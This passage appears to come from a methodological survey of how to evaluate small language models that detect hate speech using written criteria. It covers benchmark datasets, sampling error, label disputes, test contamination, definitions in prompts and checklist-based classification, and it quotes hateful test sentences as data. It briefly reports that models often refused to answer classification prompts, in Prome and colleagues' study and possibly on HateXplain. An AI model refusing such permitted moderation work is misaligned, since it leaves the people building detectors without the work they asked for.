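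Part of the failure is due to the classifier itself, which reached only 66% on the tweets even when trained on them. The labels also differ. The tweet dataset labels 19,190 offensive tweets as not hateful, and its hateful tweets are mostly about race, sexual orientation and gender. A prompted model is not trained on ETHOS, so the 54% does not apply to it directly. But a developer who keeps rewording a prompt until it does well on ETHOS is fitting it to the ETHOS labels, and may see a similar drop on other data.

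### HateCheck: matched pairs

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck* to show which kinds of post a detector gets wrong, since an overall score doesn't. They drew up 59 candidate types of post from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29 for which they could write cases with a clear label. Eighteen types are hateful, including threats, slurs, dehumanisation, hate phrased as a question and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven resemble hate but aren't hateful, such as reclaimed slurs, counter-speech, neutral mentions of a group, and abuse of objects or professions ("Artists are parasites to our society").

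The harmless cases differ from hateful ones by only a few words. "I hate immigrants" is hateful, while "I love immigrants" and "Let me be clear: I don't hate immigrants" are not. A detector that reacts to the word "hate" next to a group's name will flag the last sentence as well as the first.

Both halves of a pair have to be read together, because a detector can do well on one and badly on the other. In late 2020, Google Jigsaw's moderation tool Perspective caught 98.6% of the explicit expressions of hate but correctly passed only 3.8% of the negated ones. Another tool, SiftNinja, passed 96.2% of the negated ones, but only because it flagged almost nothing. It caught just 7.9% of the explicit hate. Overall accuracy also hides these failures, since a detector that flags every case scores 69%.

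Most HateCheck cases come from templates. The researchers wrote 460 sentences with a blank for a slur or a group, and filled the blanks with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. This produced 3,495 cases, and they wrote another 406 individually. Five annotators checked each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, so the researchers removed these and all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728.

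Templates isolate the effect of a group's name better than ordinary posts do, because posts about different groups also differ in topic and style. Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, selected 333 templates that each yield seven cases, one per group. All five detectors they tested scored the same sentences as more hateful when they named gay people, Black people or Muslims, and less hateful when they named women or disabled people. The detectors included two sizes of Meta's safety model Llama Guard 3, and the version with 8 billion parameters was less biased than the one with 1 billion.

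But templates make unrealistic posts. Jin and colleagues call the cases simplistic and boilerplate, and point to GPT-HateCheck, a more varied set that a language model generated for 24 of the 29 types. HateCheck also leaves out cases people disagree about. Röttger and colleagues excluded humour, for instance, because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. A detector can therefore do very well on HateCheck without being tested on borderline posts. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and intend the suite as a supplement to tests on real posts.

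### Sampling error

Suppose a detector labels 85% of the 998 ETHOS comments correctly. Another 998 comments collected in the same way would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures vary:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the accuracy and n the number of posts. For ETHOS, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 998), or 0.0113. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 2.2 points, in each direction, from 82.8% to 87.2%. The table gives the margins for other test sets.

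| Test data | Posts | Margin at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, reclaimed slurs only | 81 | ±7.8 points |
| A 120-comment sample of ETHOS | 120 | ±6.4 points |
| hate_sp18 test split, hateful sentences only | 246 | ±4.5 points |
| ETHOS | 998 | ±2.2 points |
| hate_sp18 test split | 1,998 | ±1.6 points |
| HateCheck | 3,728 | ±1.1 points |

The third row gives the margin for recall, which depends only on the hateful posts. *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021) used the 120-comment sample to compare zero-shot prompting with prompts that contained examples.

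Published gains of a point or two on ETHOS are therefore within sampling error unless a closer comparison shows otherwise. Mollas and colleagues reported 80.4% accuracy for a fine-tuned DistilBERT and 80.0% for a fine-tuned BERT, a difference of about four comments, and took this as confirmation that DistilBERT is better.

Two prompts can be compared more precisely when they label the same comments, because only the comments on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 60 of the 998 ETHOS comments and the new prompt is right on 35 of them. It then labels 10 more comments correctly than the old prompt, a gain of 1.0 point. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √60 / 998, or 1.5 points, so the gain could be chance. The new prompt would have to be right on at least 38 of the 60 for its gain to exceed the margin.

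Trying many prompts makes the problem worse, because the best score out of twenty is partly due to luck. The usual precaution is to choose the prompt on half of the data and report its score on the other half. With 499 comments in each half, the margin of error for a score of 85% grows to 3.1 points.

The margin in the table is too small for HateCheck because the formula assumes independent cases, and seven sentences that differ in one word are not independent. If a detector gave the same answer to every case from a template, the original 3,901 cases would be equivalent to roughly 560 independent cases (3,901² / (460 × 7.6² + 406), where 7.6 is the average number of cases per template). The margin would then be close to 3 points. Real detectors do react to the group's name, so the true margin lies between that and the one in the table.

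Macro F1 has no equally simple formula for its uncertainty. A common solution is to draw many random samples from the test set, with replacement, and measure how much the score varies between them.

### Disputed and wrong labels

Researchers measure how far annotators agree with a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

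Three of the researchers who built hate_sp18 labelled the same 1,018 sentences and agreed on 91% of them. Because most sentences are harmless, they would have agreed on about 76% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.63. *Detecting White Supremacist Hate Speech using Domain Specific Word Embedding* (2020) points out that this figure covers only that batch. Kappa is 0.81 for the yes-or-no label in ETHOS and 0.93 for HateCheck, whose cases the researchers designed to be clear.

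The 91% is also a rough ceiling for accuracy on hate_sp18, because a detector that matched the labels much more often would be copying the habits of particular annotators. A detector that flags nothing gets 88% of the hateful and harmless sentences right. On the full set, its accuracy is only about three points below a human annotator's, so macro F1 or AUC is a better choice.

Many of the disputes among De Gibert and colleagues' annotators were about the definition of hate speech. They disagreed about whether a true statement that damages a group's honour is an attack, whether a slur always is, and how to label insults to one person that mention skin colour or religion. A prompt's definition may differ from the annotators' on these points, and each resulting mismatch between the model's answer and the dataset's label counts as an error.

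Some labels are mistakes. Mollas and colleagues screened their crowdworkers with 40 test questions whose answers they had fixed in advance. The workers' feedback showed that some of those answers were wrong, including one that put a comment in the wrong category of hate. The researchers corrected the questions and later found a few more errors when they checked the finished dataset by hand.

A developer can estimate how much this matters by rereading a sample of the detector's apparent errors and sorting them into real errors, wrong labels and differences of definition. The sample should also include posts where the detector and the label agree, because both may be wrong. If the developer rereads only the apparent errors, corrections can raise the score but never lower it.

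### Test posts the model has already seen

All three sets have been public for years, so a model may have been trained on the test posts and perhaps their labels. Melis and colleagues suspect that this happened with HateCheck and Llama 3 8B, because the model did best on HateCheck without any definition in the prompt. This evidence is weak, because Llama 3 also did best without a definition on real social media posts from another dataset. The definitions may simply have made its performance worse. There is no clear information about the training data of Llama 3 or Mistral that would settle this.

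Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested the effect of exposure by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on part of the suite. Its accuracy on the rest of HateCheck rose sharply, while its macro F1 on two sets of real tweets fell. Accuracy also rose on types of case that they had held out of training, but not when they held out a whole class of related types, such as everything involving negation. The model had mostly learned the patterns of HateCheck itself. For example, every HateCheck case with spaced-out letters is hateful. After fine-tuning, the probability the model gave the harmless label for one harmless tweet, a plea for a scholarship with a space after almost every letter, fell from 98% to 1%.

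Test cases can also leak through the prompt. In *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a Delft bachelor's thesis, Bateni (2026) drew few-shot examples from HateCheck and excluded the post being tested. Bateni warns that the remaining examples may differ from the tested post only in minor details, such as the group's name. Excluding every case from the same template would prevent this.

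To check whether HateCheck was in a model's training data, a developer can write new cases for the same 29 types and compare the scores. The new cases could cover age and pregnancy, which HateCheck's definition includes but its seven groups do not. A large drop on the new cases suggests that the old ones were in the training data, provided the new ones are not harder. Real posts written after the model's release are an even safer test.

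### What all three sets lack

None of the three sets has labels for dog whistles, so a developer cannot use them to calculate how many a detector catches. HateCheck has 140 cases of implicit derogation, but they name the group openly, as in the claim that its members "belong in a zoo", whereas a dog whistle avoids the name. hate_sp18 contains some coded language. One sentence tells readers where they can probably find "hoax of the 20th century" for free. The sentence is antisemitic because the phrase denies the Holocaust, but someone who doesn't know that will see only a download tip. De Gibert and colleagues' classifiers labelled it harmless.

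The three datasets also contain little conversation. ETHOS and HateCheck consist of isolated texts, so they can't be used to test whether a detector understands a reply such as "exactly, all of them". hate_sp18 includes the identifier of each sentence's post and the sentence's position in that post, but most studies make little use of this information. A developer can use it to put the post back together, give the model the surrounding sentences and measure whether they help.

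The language is also old. The Stormfront posts and the Reddit comments in ETHOS end in 2017, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed suite cannot test how language changes. Slurs and codes that have appeared since then are missing from all three. To cover them, a developer needs recent posts from the platform where the detector will run, labelled using the criteria in the prompt. A few hundred posts are enough for a first check, unless they are sampled at random. If 5% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 hateful ones, and the margin of error on a recall of 85% would be about 16 percentage points.

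## Putting all the criteria in one prompt

The simplest way to use a list of criteria is to put them all into one zero-shot prompt and ask for a single label. Results with small models are mixed, and the same sentence can help one model and hurt another. Most of the gains are below five points of F1. To detect an effect of that size, researchers need a baseline in which the same model labels the same posts without any definition.

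*Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, compared zero-shot prompts on GPT-3.5, text-davinci (another OpenAI model) and Flan-T5. Including information about the targeted group improved results on average. Including definitions of hate speech raised scores on some datasets and lowered them on others.

### Building a definition piece by piece

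Melis and colleagues tested the definitions from their taxonomy, along with a baseline, on three models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL (about 3 billion). Besides HateCheck, they used Learning from the Worst, a collection of hard cases people wrote to fool a detector, and Measuring Hate Speech, which contains real posts from several platforms. Each model labelled 3,901 posts per dataset, about 68% of them hateful, and the prompt asked for only a 1 or a 0.

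The researchers started with their base definition and added fuller descriptions of the form of communication, the target and the problematic content, singly and in combination. They then took the version that scored best for each model and dataset and added a list of characteristics, either alone or with sentences on the consequences of hate speech, on implicit hate and on exceptions. They also tried each dataset's own definition and a definition of merely offensive language. Each model received 18 definitions per dataset, and every experiment ran three times. The table shows macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

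| Model | Test data | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Base definition | Best of 18 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 55.8 | 62.2 |
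| Mistral 7B | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No definition helped Llama on HateCheck. Its score fell from 84.8 to about 80 with the crafted definitions and to 76.7 with HateCheck's own. The fuller descriptions didn't raise Mistral's score there, but it rose to 80.7 once the definition included a list of characteristics and mentioned implicit hate, and to 81.7 when it also mentioned consequences. The fuller descriptions raised Flan-T5's score by one to four points on every dataset, and the later additions didn't raise it further.

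The last column makes definitions look better than they are, because it picks the highest of 18 scores on the same posts. The base definition was not selected this way, and on average it scored 0.9 points below the prompt with no definition. It lowered the score in five of the nine rows, as did the dataset's own definition, which is surprising because the labels are supposed to follow that definition.

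Wording also affects the score. Melis and colleagues count the same elements in their base definition and in the one that comes with Measuring Hate Speech, yet Llama scored 70.7 with the first and 74.2 with the second. That 3.5-point difference is larger than four of the six gains in the table, so a developer who tests only one phrasing of a criterion cannot tell whether the criterion or its phrasing caused a change in score.

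Randomness in the models' answers may also explain part of Flan-T5's low scores. The researchers let all three models sample their answers with some randomness, and Flan-T5 gave the same answer in all three runs for only about 75% of the HateCheck posts, compared with 94% for Llama and 96% for Mistral. A developer can switch this randomness off.

### What one extra sentence changes

HateCheck sorts its cases by type, so Melis and colleagues could see which errors each sentence affected. The table gives the share of cases the models misclassified in three of their groups. Harmless lookalikes include counter-speech, negated hate, reclaimed slurs and abuse of individuals. Misspelled hate contains altered letters or spaces. Indirectly phrased hate includes implicit insults and hate phrased as a question or an opinion.

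| Model | Definition in the prompt | Harmless lookalikes | Misspelled hate | Indirectly phrased hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.6% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | With implicit hate | 67.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | With implicit hate and exceptions | 60.3% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 34.8% | 20.8% | 18.8% |
| Mistral 7B | With implicit hate | 28.4% | 19.8% | 15.7% |
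| Mistral 7B | With implicit hate and exceptions | 26.0% | 24.2% | 21.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | None | 58.2% | 19.5% | 14.1% |
| Flan-T5-XL | With implicit hate | 49.4% | 22.1% | 13.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL | With implicit hate and exceptions | 48.5% | 21.6% | 13.5% |

For each model, the last two rows differ only in the exceptions clause, which covers attacks on personality, ideas or opinions. In all three models, the clause reduced errors on harmless lookalikes and increased errors on indirectly phrased hate. Mistral also missed more misspelled hate, although the clause has nothing to do with spelling. The clause seems to have made Mistral less likely to flag text in general, not just better at recognising the exceptions.

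The sentence on implicit hate works in the opposite direction, by adding that hate speech can be indirect or coded and can use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. Including it with the list of characteristics raised Mistral's macro F1 on HateCheck by 3.9 points, lowered Llama's by 2.3 and left Flan-T5's unchanged. Mistral had room to improve because it tends to miss hate. On average across the definitions, it misclassified 42% of the implicit insults, compared with 5% for Llama. Llama tends to over-flag, and encouraging it to look for hidden hate made that worse.

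None of the definitions stopped the models from misclassifying counter-speech that quotes hate. A typical post quotes someone saying "I hate gay people" and calls that person a bigot. Averaged over all the definitions, Llama misclassified 93.75% of these cases, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. The exceptions clause doesn't mention quotation, but even with definitions that mention context, Llama 3 8B misclassified between 66% and 84% of such posts in Dragomir's experiments.

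By default, Llama misclassified 71% of reclaimed slurs, Flan-T5 48% and Mistral only 5%. Adding a clause on reclaimed slurs would therefore address a serious weakness in Llama but almost none in Mistral.

### Laws and platform policies

Melis and colleagues kept each dataset's original labels whatever definition they put in the prompt, so a model that faithfully followed a narrower definition would have lost points. Bunovska's relabelled HateCheck avoids this problem. The thesis tested Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B with the Bulgarian and Croatian laws, Reddit's and Meta's policies, and two definitions written from the Khurana criteria, one with explicit exclusions and one without. The table compares results without and with the definition in the prompt. F1 is for the hateful class only.

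| Definition | Flan-T5: F1 | Flan-T5: false positive rate | Qwen2.5-3B: F1 | Qwen2.5-3B: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 0.522 → 0.563 | 66.1% → 54.1% | 0.483 → 0.499 | 81.9% → 76.8% |
| Croatian law | 0.855 → 0.870 | 42.5% → 28.9% | 0.832 → 0.846 | 66.0% → 55.6% |
| Meta's policy | 0.855 → 0.864 | 42.5% → 32.4% | 0.832 → 0.825 | 66.0% → 69.9% |
| Reddit's policy | 0.766 → 0.813 | 53.6% → 38.6% | 0.726 → 0.742 | 74.1% → 68.1% |
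| Five criteria | 0.666 → 0.698 | 60.3% → 51.0% | 0.622 → 0.625 | 78.4% → 77.4% |
| Five criteria with exclusions | 0.666 → 0.705 | 60.3% → 49.1% | 0.622 → 0.622 | 78.4% → 78.1% |

The rows are not comparable because each definition has its own labels. Within a row, F1 changes by less than 0.05, while the false positive rate falls by up to 15 points. The largest fall was for Flan-T5 with Reddit's policy, where, judging from the rates, the model wrongly flagged about 270 fewer posts and missed only about seven more hateful ones. F1 understates this improvement because it does not count the harmless posts that the model correctly leaves unflagged.

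The changes are small compared with the differences between the definitions. More than twice as many cases are hateful under the Croatian law as under the Bulgarian one. The thesis's figures imply that Flan-T5 flagged 75% of the cases with no definition, 65% with the Bulgarian law and 67% with the Croatian one. Qwen flagged 87%, 83% and 82%. Both models flagged somewhat fewer cases with a law in the prompt, but neither came close to adjusting its labels to the particular law.

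Flan-T5 did follow some criteria. It flagged "Men are a pest" without a definition and with the Croatian law, but not with the Bulgarian law or Reddit's policy, neither of which covers attacks on men. Its answers for these three definitions match the relabelled data. But it also failed to flag the sentence under Meta's policy, where it should count as hate. Qwen flagged it under all six definitions. These examples come from ten cases that Bunovska drew from those where Flan-T5 had corrected at least one error, so they show that the model can follow a definition, but not how often it does.

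Meta's policy is the only definition that lowered Qwen's F1. It changed 193 of Qwen's labels, and only 38% of the changes were corrections. Bunovska suggests that the policy's length may be the cause. The version in the prompt has about 260 words, but Reddit's policy has about 245 and was among the most helpful definitions for both models. Reddit's policy gives concrete examples of hateful posts, while Meta's refers to two tiers of severity "described below" that the prompt does not include. For a small model, missing text may be a bigger problem than length, although the experiment did not test this.

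Statutes are even harder to apply when the question is whether a post is illegal. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with legal or criminological training whether 100 hateful tweets were prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The experts needed about ten hours each and often disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.19 for the Greek law and a little over 0.4 for the other two. Each tweet's score, from 0 to 3, was the number of experts who considered it prosecutable. The researchers then asked Qwen2 7B and the much larger Llama 3 70B to predict the score, with and without the law in the prompt.

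Adding the law to zero-shot prompts reduced the average error in three of the six combinations of model and country and increased it in the other three. For Qwen2, the error fell from 1.33 to 1.07 points for Italy but rose from 1.31 to 1.51 for the United Kingdom. Always answering "not prosecutable" would have been more accurate than even the best zero-shot result, with an average error against the experts' scores of 0.76 points for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the United Kingdom. Korre and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to apply the laws and rely on what they learned in pretraining. The sample is small, and the disagreement among the experts limits how well any model could do.

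### The same text in different models

The same definition can make one model flag more posts and another flag fewer. Dragomir gave the same seven definitions to Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and scored every run against HateCheck's original labels. With the definition from Croatian law, Llama had its highest false positive rate, 47%, and missed only 2% of the hateful posts. Qwen had its lowest false positive rate, 21%, and missed 18%. Dragomir did not run the models without a definition, so the results show how the definitions compare with each other but not whether any of them is better than none.

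For Llama, accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% across all seven definitions, while the false positive rate ranged from 32% to 47%. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because most HateCheck cases are hateful. If 5% of 10,000 posts were hateful and Llama kept the same error rates, it would catch 485 hateful posts and wrongly flag 4,085 harmless ones with the basic definition. With Reddit's policy, it would catch 470 and wrongly flag 3,040, missing 15 more hateful posts but raising about 1,000 fewer false alarms. Real harmless posts are mostly easier to classify than HateCheck's, so the actual number of false alarms should be lower, but the same comparison applies.

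*Cost-Effective Hate Speech Detection in Portuguese Using Lightweight LLMs* (Cardoso, Ribeiro and Batista, 2026) found similar differences between model families. The researchers tested seven models on 1,630 posts from X and YouTube that trained social psychologists and linguists had annotated. Six of the models have 3 to 27 billion parameters, and Google does not disclose the size of the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. For each of 29 labels, from hate speech in general to irony and fear, the prompt contained one question, a short definition and the post. Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, caught most positive cases but flagged too many posts for almost every label. Two Mistral models, with 12 and 24 billion parameters, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more positive cases.

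The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest accuracy, but its F1 scores were so poor that the researchers dropped it from the detailed analysis. Most of the 29 labels are rare, so a model that nearly always answers "no" gets high accuracy. Mistral Small 3.2 24B was the most balanced. Only two of the seven models are clearly under the limit of about 10 billion parameters, and the researchers think the larger of them, Llama 3.1 8B, would need some fine-tuning. All the prompts contained definitions, so the study doesn't show what effect they had.

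The effect of a definition can also depend on whether it describes harmless posts. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection*, Prome, Tamiti and Barua (2025) tested a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Bengali, English, German and Hindi posts, with the non-English posts translated into English. Defining only hate speech barely helped, but defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised weighted F1, which averages the classes in proportion to their size, by about 7% on average. The baseline was only 33 to 38 out of 100 because the model usually refused to answer, so the definitions may have helped mainly by reducing refusals.

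### Why criteria help or hurt

One explanation is that a model already has its own notion of hate speech and largely keeps to it. Mistral's results fit this. On HateCheck and Learning from the Worst, it did at least as well with the definition of offensive language as with any fuller description of hate speech. Melis and colleagues infer that its built-in notion of hate speech is close to offensive language.

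In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to explain in their own words what makes content toxic. They then measured how similar each explanation was to a dataset's definition. Across 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy tended to be higher when the explanation was closer to the definition. The correlation was 0.41 after controlling for differences between datasets, which accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. This does not prove that a model's built-in notion of toxicity causes the accuracy, because a generally stronger model might do better on both measures.

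Their other results are stronger evidence that prompts can only improve accuracy so much. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made with the bare task name, and the models were especially likely to repeat errors they had made with high confidence. Prompts can also make correct answers wrong. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 posts correctly, a prompt that fixes 34.8% of the errors gains 70 posts, but getting just under 9% of the previously correct posts wrong would cancel that gain.

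The models do respond to definitions, though. When Casanova and colleagues gave them a definition from the wrong dataset, the labels shifted towards it, but the models' stated confidence stayed the same. A developer who pastes in the wrong policy will therefore get different labels and can't rely on the models' stated confidence to catch the mistake.

There is only weak evidence for another explanation, that small models do worse with long prompts. In the first stage of the experiments by Melis and colleagues, Mistral's HateCheck score fell almost steadily as the definition got longer (correlation −0.96). But its best score came in the second stage, with a definition longer than any in the first. Flan-T5, the smallest of the three models, tended to do better with longer definitions. In Bunovska's thesis, the shortest definition, about 40 words, barely helped Qwen, while laws and policies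 several times as long mostly helped. The strongest evidence for a length effect comes from the British statute, by far the longest of the three that Korre and colleagues used. It increased the 7-billion-parameter model's error and reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's. However, this comparison covers only one statute and two models, and the models differ in more than size.

A third possibility is that the models saw the test data in training, which is also the suspected reason for Llama's high score on HateCheck without a definition. Flan-T5's results give this some support. Of the three models, it is the only one that Melis and colleagues are certain did not train on these datasets, and the only one that improved with definitions on all three datasets. But Flan-T5 also had the most room to improve. Casanova and colleagues gave models the first 40% of a post and measured how closely they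 reproduced the rest. Models that reproduced more of the text were no more accurate. This weakens the explanation in general but does not settle it for HateCheck, which was not among their datasets, and their measure cannot detect memorised labels.

Most of the results fit the explanation that criteria mainly move the threshold for flagging. The exceptions clause lowered false alarms and raised misses, the sentence on implicit hate made Llama flag more of everything, and Dragomir's definitions changed the balance of Llama's errors but barely affected its accuracy. A shifting threshold also explains why the effect depends on the model, because a definition that encourages flagging helps a model that misses hate and harms one that already over-flags. With Llama, even the crafted definition that did best on HateCheck raised errors on harmless lookalikes from 48% to 60%. Errors on indirectly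 phrased hate fell only from 1.7% to 1.6%, because Llama already caught nearly all of it.

The threshold can't explain all the results. With the list of characteristics and the sentence on implicit hate, Mistral made fewer errors than without a definition, both on harmless lookalikes and on the two kinds of hate in the table. Qwen2.5 7B flagged fewer harmless posts and missed fewer hateful ones with Reddit's policy than with the basic definition. Both results suggest that the models separated hateful from harmless posts modestly better. Some definitions make separation worse. With the Croatian law, Qwen raised 15 fewer false alarms but missed 286 more hateful posts than with a definition that required explicit endorsement of harm.

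Flan-T5's large drop in false alarms with Reddit's policy is harder to interpret because its recall also fell, so a stricter threshold could fully explain the change. A model that catches 96% of the hateful posts and flags more than half of the harmless ones can often stop flagging many of the weakest cases without losing much recall. The yes-or-no answers that Bunovska, Melis and colleagues, and Dragomir recorded are not enough to tell whether only the threshold changed.

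To test whether the criteria help a particular model, a developer can record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" with and without them and compare recall at the same false positive rate. If recall is the same, the criteria only moved the threshold, and the developer can get the same result with the shorter prompt and a different cutoff. If recall is higher with the criteria, the longer prompt is worth using. The results without criteria also show which sentences to try adding. A model that misses hate may benefit from a sentence on implicit hate, while one that flags too much needs exceptions, which for Llama 3 8B should cover quotation first.

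## Asking about each criterion separately

A prompt that lists every criterion returns a single label, so a developer can't see which criterion decided it. The alternative is to ask about each criterion separately and combine the answers. In *xList-Hate*, by Girón, Miralles and colleagues, a language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, and a small decision tree fitted to labelled posts turns the answers into a label. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), the model instead rates how well each adjective on a list fits the post, and a second step classifies the post from those ratings.

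### Ten questions and a decision tree

Girón and colleagues drew their questions from the definitions of five organisations, including the United Nations and UNESCO, and five social media platforms.

| Question | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Target | Does the text target someone because of a protected characteristic? |
| 2. Hostility | Does it insult or express contempt for them because of that characteristic? |
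| 3. Slurs | Does it use slurs, epithets or negative stereotypes about a group? |
| 4. Dehumanisation | Does it compare a group to something subhuman or demonise it as a threat? |
| 5. Scapegoating | Does it blame a group for social problems because of its identity? |
| 6. Exclusion | Does it call for shutting a group out or denying it equal rights? |
| 7. Threat | Does it threaten a group or wish it harm? |
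| 8. Incitement | Does it call on others to attack a group? |
| 9. Endorsement | Does the speaker mean the message, rather than quote, report or joke? |
| 10. Effect | Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity? |

The method has four steps:

1. The program sends the model one question with a short rationale, some worked examples and the post. The rationale for the target question, for instance, rules out political belief, occupation and fandom.
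2. The model writes a brief justification and then Yes or No. If the answer is unreadable, the program forces one by comparing probabilities.
3. The program repeats this for the other nine questions in separate prompts, so the model never sees its earlier answers. It records the answers as a row of ten ones and zeros, which has 1,024 possible values.
4. The decision tree turns the row into a label.

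None of the prompts ask the model whether a text is hate speech. Girón and colleagues add that the prompts don't even imply that question, but each one begins by telling the model that it is an expert in hate speech detection.

A decision tree is a flowchart that a program learns from labelled data. At each branch, the program picks the question that best separates hateful posts from harmless ones. The standard measure is impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of hateful posts in a group. Suppose 40 of 100 training posts are hateful, which gives an impurity of 0.48. The model answers Yes to the dehumanisation question for 30 posts, 27 of them hateful, and No for the other 70, 13 of them hateful. These two groups have impurities of 0.18 and 0.30, or 0.27 on average when weighted by size, so the question lowers impurity by 0.21. The program calculates this reduction for all ten questions,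 branches on the one with the largest, and does the same within each group.

The final groups are called leaves. Girón and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 1% of the training data, so a tree has at most 100 leaves. Each new post's score is the share of training posts in its leaf that are hateful.

The tree they show uses answers from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, well above the limit for a small model, and they fitted it on Measuring Hate Speech. One post in their examples says that "women ain't shit". It takes this path:

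1. Slurs: Yes, because the model treats the phrase as an epithet.
2. Endorsement: Yes, because the writer states a personal belief.
3. Threat: No.
4. Dehumanisation: Yes.
5. Scapegoating: No, because the writer does not blame women for any social problem.

In the leaf at the end of this path, 60% of the training posts are hateful, so the tree labels the post hate speech, which matches the dataset's label. Only five of the ten answers affected the label, and the longest path among the paper's examples uses six. A program that asked the questions in the tree's order could skip about half of the calls, but it would have to send the rest one after another instead of all at once.

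### How much the checklist gained

The baseline was a zero-shot prompt for a yes-or-no label, with no checklist. Each checklist score below is an average over trees fitted on labels from datasets other than the one used for testing. The table shows AUC for the zero-shot prompt and the checklist.

| Model | ETHOS | hate_sp18 | HateCheck | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
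| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.713 → 0.724 | 0.726 → 0.708 | 0.718 → 0.743 | 0.534 → 0.519 | 0.599 → 0.634 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.804 → 0.883 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.783 → 0.898 | 0.621 → 0.767 | 0.691 → 0.815 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.819 → 0.882 | 0.797 → 0.860 | 0.812 → 0.880 | 0.619 → 0.806 | 0.671 → 0.819 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.853 → 0.908 | 0.800 → 0.877 | 0.835 → 0.935 | 0.621 → 0.797 | 0.696 → 0.811 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 0.799 → 0.804 | 0.795 → 0.784 | 0.803 → 0.853 | 0.562 → 0.608 | 0.648 → 0.725 |

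The three models in the middle rows improved on every dataset, with AUC gains of 0.05 to 0.19. A change of threshold can't explain these gains, because AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

The first row is probably too favourable. The paper reports each tree's score separately, and for Llama 1B on ETHOS these are 0.698, 0.557 and 0.745. Their average is 0.667, not the 0.724 in the table, which puts the checklist below the zero-shot prompt. The same calculation gives 0.623 on hate_sp18 instead of 0.708. The other small models' rows match the averages of their separate scores to within a few thousandths.

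The 1-billion-parameter model's answers to the ten questions seem to contain too little information for any tree to use. The tree reached only 0.642 even when Girón and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same dataset, Measuring Hate Speech. Fine-tuning the same model on the same posts gave 0.894, so the model can learn to tell the posts apart.

Girón and colleagues suggest that compression hurt the 8-billion-parameter model. They ran a copy that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes its file smaller than the 3-billion model's. But they compressed the 12- and 27-billion Gemma models and the 24-billion Mistral in the same way, and all three gained clearly. The 8-billion model's problem is concentrated in HateXplain. On ETHOS, its trees from Measuring Hate Speech and hate_sp18 scored 0.850 and 0.845, well above the zero-shot 0.799, while its tree from HateXplain scored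 0.717 and pulled the average down. The model may have answered badly on HateXplain posts, perhaps because it refused many of them and the program then forced a guess. Running the uncompressed model would show how much compression matters.

### Did splitting the questions cause the gain?

The checklist asks more questions than the zero-shot prompt, but it also includes rationales and worked examples in its prompts and uses a tree trained on thousands of labelled posts. Girón and colleagues did not test a single prompt that lists the same ten criteria with the same examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from asking about each criterion separately.

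The baseline may also be weaker than necessary because it scores each post by the probability of Yes after the model has written a justification. The justification usually implies an answer, so most scores are probably close to 0 or 1 and rank the posts only coarsely.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, ran the missing kind of control. They tested ten models in two ways, using the same definition, questions and rule for combining criteria. In one, the model applied all of these and returned one label. In the other, it answered the two or three questions separately and a program applied the rule. For HateCheck, the questions were whether the text targets someone because of a protected characteristic and whether it is abusive, and the rule required Yes to both.

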